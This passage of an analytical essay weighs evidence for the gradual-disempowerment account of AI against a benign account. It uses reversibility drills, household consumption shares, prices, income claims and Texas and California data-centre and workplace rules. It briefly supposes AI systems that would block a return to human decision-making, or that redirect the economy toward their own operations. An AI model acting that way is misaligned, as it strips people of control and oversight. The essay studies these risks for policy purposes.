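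The count also can't detect rubber-stamping, because it is the same whether five people always follow an AI's advice or make up their own minds. It could also wrongly suggest that people have lost influence, because an AI member that votes faithfully for absent citizens might increase their influence while reducing the number of all-human coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions. This would stop an organisation from openly excluding people, but it could satisfy the rule with people who approve everything.

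In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition makes every decision. A human dictator would also be such a coalition, so it matters who or what makes up the coalition, as well as whether one exists. Their most useful recommendation for monitoring AI is probably to benchmark reversibility, which means finding out whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. Boudreaux told RAND that people might be unable to restore it because the AI systems in control would have to agree, nobody still had the skills, or removing the systems had become too costly and complex.

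### Reversibility drills

An organisation could run drills to test whether its staff can still manage without the AI system. The welfare office might have staff handle a random tenth of its claims without the system for two weeks each year. Auditors would record how long staff took to reach an acceptable standard, how many mistakes they made and what the drill cost. If staff needed three days in the first year, eight in the second and 20 in the third, the office would be losing its ability to manage without the system, even though it still handled claims well on ordinary days.

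An office can fail the drill for innocent reasons. If AI lets it handle ten times as many claims, no reasonable number of staff could do all the work by hand, just as a modern bank couldn't return to paper ledgers. The drill should therefore also test whether the office can switch to another supplier's system or change the rules that the present one applies. People who can do either promptly have kept much of their power to redirect the work. But switching systems would prove little if every available system came from the same company.

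The probabilities below are judgements about what researchers might find by 2030 in a broad sample of important public agencies and firms.

| Result | Disempowerment | Benign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems make a larger share of decisions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| People override AI less often | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| People do worse when the AI is taken away | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Experienced users intervene less, though errors are as common | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
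| Staff can't predict the main effects of a new instruction | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Staff miss most serious planted errors | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| Most organisations can neither take work back nor switch systems | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |

The first two results mainly measure delegation, which both accounts predict. The third distinguishes the accounts a little better, but it includes skills that people can safely lose. The last four distinguish them better still because they concern whether people could change what happens. Simply multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence, though, because staff who no longer understand the work will tend to fail several of the tests at once.

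Good results would also be evidence. If most organisations passed their drills, the ratio would be 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67, which would weakly favour the benign account. This evidence can't be much stronger in 2030, because disempowerment might still be at an early stage.

### From one office to a civilisation

A workplace can lose control of its AI system without the public losing influence. If a shop's staff can't question the software that orders its stock, customers can still go elsewhere and a court can still hold the owner responsible. The public can also lose influence even if every workplace keeps excellent reviewers. The hammer manufacturer might understand his robots perfectly and be able to switch them off, but switching them off would lose him his customers to a rival.

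Testing institutions one at a time can also overstate reversibility, because they may rely on the same backup staff. Suppose 100 hospitals would each need 20 temporary specialists to manage without AI, and the national pool has 200. Any one hospital could pass a drill by drawing on the pool. If all of them had to stop using AI in the same week, they would need 2,000 specialists, and the pool could fully supply only ten hospitals.

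Skills may decline in a similar way across a whole society. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model in which people who can get good answers from AI put less effort into learning. Because their learning also adds to shared knowledge, each person's sensible choice leaves others with less to draw on. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good. Shared knowledge also has a tipping point. This is a theoretical result, and the colonoscopy and coding studies don't show that any society is near that point.

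Researchers could narrow the gap by choosing workplaces at random, including reluctant ones, and by jointly testing organisations that depend on one another. A joint drill would reveal the shortage of specialists that 100 separate drills had missed. Bank regulators already do something similar when they examine what would happen if many banks came under strain at the same time.

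## What would the economy and the state show?

Researchers need national statistics and a close look at political disputes to tell whether the economy as a whole still makes what people want, and whether a government can still impose a rule that costs AI companies money. A joint drill couldn't show either, though it could show whether a country's hospitals can manage without AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest new statistics such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour's and capital's, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Neither is standard yet, but some existing figures also help.

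### What is the output for?

American consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 per cent of GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so most of what the economy makes is for people to use. In relative disempowerment, they expect almost all activity to eventually serve AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to people. Under the benign account, companies build the same infrastructure because it helps them make things people will buy, and household consumption eventually catches up.

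The investment surge of 2026 fits both predictions, because investment comes before consumption, just as a baker buys ovens before she sells any bread. Texas is at this early stage with data centres. Google announced a $40 billion investment in the state in November 2025 (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*), and SpaceX is planning a $24 billion data centre there.

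Plans also overstate how much has changed. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users have asked the state's main grid for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, and that about 90 per cent of the requests come from data centres. But Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026) reports that the chair of the state's utility regulator said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Six finished buildings at a large campus in Abilene total about 618 megawatts, or 0.13 per cent of the requests.

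The table shows two imaginary economies whose output grows by 10 per cent a year. In both, a five-year building boom lowers households' share of output from 70 to 60 per cent.

| Year | Output | Household consumption, benign | Household consumption, disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 (70%) | 70 (70%) |
| 5 | 161 | 97 (60%) | 97 (60%) |
| 15 | 418 | 292 (70%) | 125 (30%) |

Nobody could tell the two apart in year 5. By year 15 their shares differ greatly, although households in the second economy still consume 79 per cent more than they did at the start. Fifteen years seems a reasonable time to wait because, if chips last about five years, companies would have replaced them at least twice by then, and any computers built to serve households should already be serving them.

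A low household share would not be enough to show disempowerment. In China the share has stayed around 40 per cent for many years, partly because people save so much, yet they have become much richer. Researchers would therefore also need to trace what the computers are used for. A data centre that runs hospital records serves patients, even though statisticians count its construction as investment. The probability that households' share falls for 15 years and most computing comes to serve other AI systems might be 0.4 under the disempowerment account and 0.1 under the benign one, a ratio of 4. The ratio for the surge so far is about 1.1. If companies abandoned most of their plans and left the chips idle, the slow-change account would become more likely instead.

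### Which prices rise?

Kulveit and colleagues expect that in absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Goods that need a lot of these would become more expensive first, and some necessities might later become unavailable, while cognitive work stayed cheap. A family might have an excellent tutor and endless entertainment but struggle to afford heating. In the benign account, some goods may also become scarce, but suppliers would build more and incomes would keep up.

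Many services become more expensive for an ordinary reason that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Suppose factories become more productive and wages double across the economy, while a haircut still takes half an hour. Barbers will want the higher wage too, so the price of a haircut roughly doubles, while a television still costs the same. But a customer still works about half an hour to pay for the haircut. If data centres outbid households for electricity, its price could double while pay stayed the same, and the customer would have to work twice as long for the same heating. Researchers should therefore compare prices with incomes, and look at things that need a lot of land or energy but little labour.

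Kern reports that rents in Abilene have already risen by nearly 50 per cent. The increase is more likely to come from construction workers competing with residents for housing than from machines displacing people from the land. Estimates of the permanent jobs range from about 100 to 1,000, so many of the workers should leave. If rents then fell, demand for land for the machines would have had little to do with the increase.

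Electricity requires a different comparison because everyone on a grid shares its costs. A town 200 miles from any data centre may pay almost as much extra as a town next to one. Researchers could compare bills on the main Texas grid with those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside its region. But those counties use other grids, which may have their own data centres. The energy shock from the war with Iran has also made this year's prices hard to interpret anywhere.

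The local rents are weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Stronger evidence would be a decade in which food, heating and modest housing rose faster than typical incomes, including benefits and dividends, even though suppliers had added a lot of capacity, because AI systems were using most of it. That might have a probability of 0.25 under the disempowerment account and 0.06 under the benign one, a ratio of about 4. If it didn't happen, the ratio would be 0.75 / 0.94, or about 0.8. Duvenaud expects shortages only after the machine economy has doubled many times, so ten years of affordable heating would do little to rule them out. Planning rules are the main confounder for land, because they can make housing scarce even in a city with no data centres.

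### Who has a claim on the income?

If most income comes from machines, people will depend on their legal claims to it. Duvenaud's example of English aristocrats shows how owners can fall behind as an economy grows. Suppose a family receives 10 units of income in an economy of 100. If the economy grows tenfold while the family's income slips to 9.5, its share of the total falls from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

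In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud also mentions kings who began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act. He fears that people could become the nominal owners of a machine economy they don't understand, and that their property rights might then not hold.

Duvenaud admits to having no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small rent, which is a considerable gap in the case for absolute disempowerment. He imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's. One thousandth of an economy a thousand times as large would equal everything the world produces now, so people would have to lose nearly all their claims before they became poor. This gap matters much less for relative disempowerment, since someone can collect a comfortable rent without having any say in what produces it.

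Different claims give their holders different amounts of say:

| Claim | What it depends on | How holders could redirect the income |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares in an AI company | Courts | Replace the directors |
| A pension or index fund | Courts | Persuade the fund's managers |
| A public dividend or benefit | The legislature | Vote |
| A local tax on data centres | State law | Lobby the council or the state |

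The public dividend is the most widely shared of these, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it moves the problem without solving it. Citizens would depend on payments from a government that was funded by taxes on AI and, like a rentier state, no longer needed to tax their earnings.

Texas shows how hard it can be to find out who holds the claims. When the governor ordered an audit of data centres in August, regulators had to ask the developers who owned and controlled each project. ERCOT, which operates the main grid, has since asked developers for permission to publish individual figures, but only on energy, water, noise and location. The public also has a claim, through taxes. Oracle, the software company that uses the Abilene campus, says the city will collect about $30 million a year from it even after a tax reduction. But a state exemption in place since 2015 lets large data centres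 avoid sales tax on many purchases for 20 years. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that some legislators have proposed ending such tax breaks. If they succeeded and the companies paid, the public would have a larger claim.

People will probably receive nearly all AI income in the next few years under either account, so observing this would barely help tell them apart. Its likelihood ratio, the probability under the disempowerment account divided by the probability under the benign one, is about one. A better test would be whether people can enforce their claims in a dispute, such as when members of a pension fund want an AI company to give up some profit to keep hospitals staffed. Suppose researchers found in 2035 that most households held claims they could enforce in such disputes. The probability of that finding might be 0.2 under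 the disempowerment account and 0.5 under the benign one, a ratio of 0.4. If they found that most households did not hold such claims, the ratio would be only 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5), because share ownership was very unequal long before AI.

### Can people restrain profitable automation?

Duvenaud expects politicians to promise protection from automation without having "viable policy levers" to provide it. On the benign account, governments can limit AI where people persistently want them to, even if the limit costs companies money. Two American cases from 2026 are relevant, but both are unresolved.

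On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the main Texas grid until regulators had completed the audit. He had signed the sales-tax exemption and had long courted the industry, but rural communities had begun to object to the strain on water and power. The order might not apply to projects with their own power supply or outside the grid's region, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The state's agriculture commissioner called the order "all hat and no cattle", as Jacobs reported in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

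Even so, the threat got companies to respond. Jacobs reports that only 28 of 377 firms had answered an earlier state survey's questions about water and power. This time the governor said that projects must be denied a connection if they failed to comply, and 95 per cent of projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Publishing the answers was optional, and by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects were willing to do so. Texas evidently still has influence over these companies when it can withhold something they need.

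Enforcement was weaker. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the agency said it suspended the permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers submit paper applications for staff to review. So officials could take the work back from an automated system, but only after outsiders had pointed out the problem.

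Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Her campaign had predicted that he would lift his pause on 4 November. On 13 November, four weeks before ERCOT's findings were due, his office sent the notice that restarted environmental permits. The prediction was nine days early, but it named a date and could have been badly wrong.

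When the restriction vanished, voters had just replaced the politician in office with someone who wanted a stronger one. Someone who looked only at the permits would miss this, and might see a popular restriction that vanished once a politician no longer needed votes. Elections depend on many issues, so we can't infer that voters replaced him because of data centres. Opponents also weren't mainly trying to stop automation, and a state could move every data centre away from homes and reservoirs without saving anyone's job. We will learn more from the Texas case after Hinojosa takes office in January, if legislators pass a costly limit and developers threaten to build elsewhere.

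California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, starting in July 2027. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that if an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate its output with the underlying information or with other evidence, such as witness interviews. The employer can't use output that the person is unable to corroborate.

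The rule directly targets rubber-stamping, but employers might still find it cheaper to ignore. The law firm Crowell & Moring described a version of the bill with civil penalties of $500 per violation, along with possible punitive damages and legal fees. If a proper check cost $200 and the employer risked only the $500, skipping the check would save money on average if the chance of getting caught was below 40 per cent. Auditors could test compliance by planting errors, such as plainly unfounded recommendations to dismiss people.

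The law is also narrow. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring and promotion, and an employer who complies with SB 947 may still replace a whole department with AI. A companion law requires notices of mass layoffs caused by automation to include the number of workers affected and the functions automated. This should provide better data from 2027.

The probabilities below are judgments about a popular restriction that would cost AI companies or their customers a lot of money. Each is conditional on the restriction having passed the previous stage.

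| Stage | Disempowerment | Benign | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators enact it | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| Regulators enforce it | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| It lasts ten years | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.9 |

Enactment is weak evidence, because politicians like to be seen acting whether or not they can change anything. Enforcement is better evidence, because companies then have to give something up. Survival is the best evidence, because it gives competitors time to exploit the restriction. A restriction that passed all three stages would have a combined ratio of 0.21, favouring the benign account by nearly 5 to 1. One that failed at any stage would have a ratio of 1.4, which only slightly favours disempowerment, because laws often failed before AI too. Survival should count only while people still want the restriction, because if they changed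 their minds and legislators repealed it, the repeal would show that they still had influence.

The two cases have barely started by this standard. California has enacted a modest limit but has not yet enforced it, while Texas has enforced a temporary limit unevenly. Their combined ratio is perhaps 0.9.

### Does resistance refute the account or delay it?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios leave out events like these. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He also expects feedback that reduces it, as people interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers at risk now are often skilled professionals,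 who may be better at organising than earlier generations.

He adds that people may act before AI becomes powerful enough to threaten them, because a widely believed forecast of disempowerment could provoke the resistance that prevents it. He calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity". He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union and China have very different institutions from America's. That divergence makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

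The objection is strongest against a smooth decline that nobody opposes. Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, but they expect competitors to displace those who resist, and think automated police and armies could make protest ineffective. The Luddites fit their view at least as well as Jedlička's, since the machines spread anyway. The key question is whether resistance can hold against competition. New York has imposed a statewide moratorium on data centres, so researchers could track whether places with strict limits lose industry, tax revenue and political weight to places without them. If the places with strict limits did lose these, and then gave up limits their citizens still wanted, that would considerably strengthen the disempowerment account.

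Jedlička gives good reasons to put less weight on a smooth decline. But he accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, that governments may crush a revolt and entrench themselves for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest. With these exceptions, almost nothing that happens in the next 20 years could prove him wrong.

Supporters of the disempowerment account can similarly explain away either result. If a restriction fails, they can say that competition defeated it. If it succeeds, they can say that it only delayed the inevitable. Delay is possible, but they have to decide beforehand how much weight to give it. If someone predicts that resistance will hold until 2037 and then collapse, its holding until then doesn't count against their view, but its failing in 2029 should. Claiming afterwards that they expected the delay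 adds no support. Someone who expects competition to defeat every costly limit within ten years makes a riskier prediction and can learn more from the result.

A usable prediction would specify the restrictions, the date and how much to revise the odds of disempowerment. For example, a supporter could list ten costly and popular limits in 2027 and agree to divide her odds by four if regulators were still enforcing at least seven of them in 2037 and the places with those limits had not fallen behind economically. An optimist could agree to multiply his odds by three if no more than two remained while majorities still wanted all ten. Even a delay might change the outcome, though, if people used the extra years to build lasting controls.
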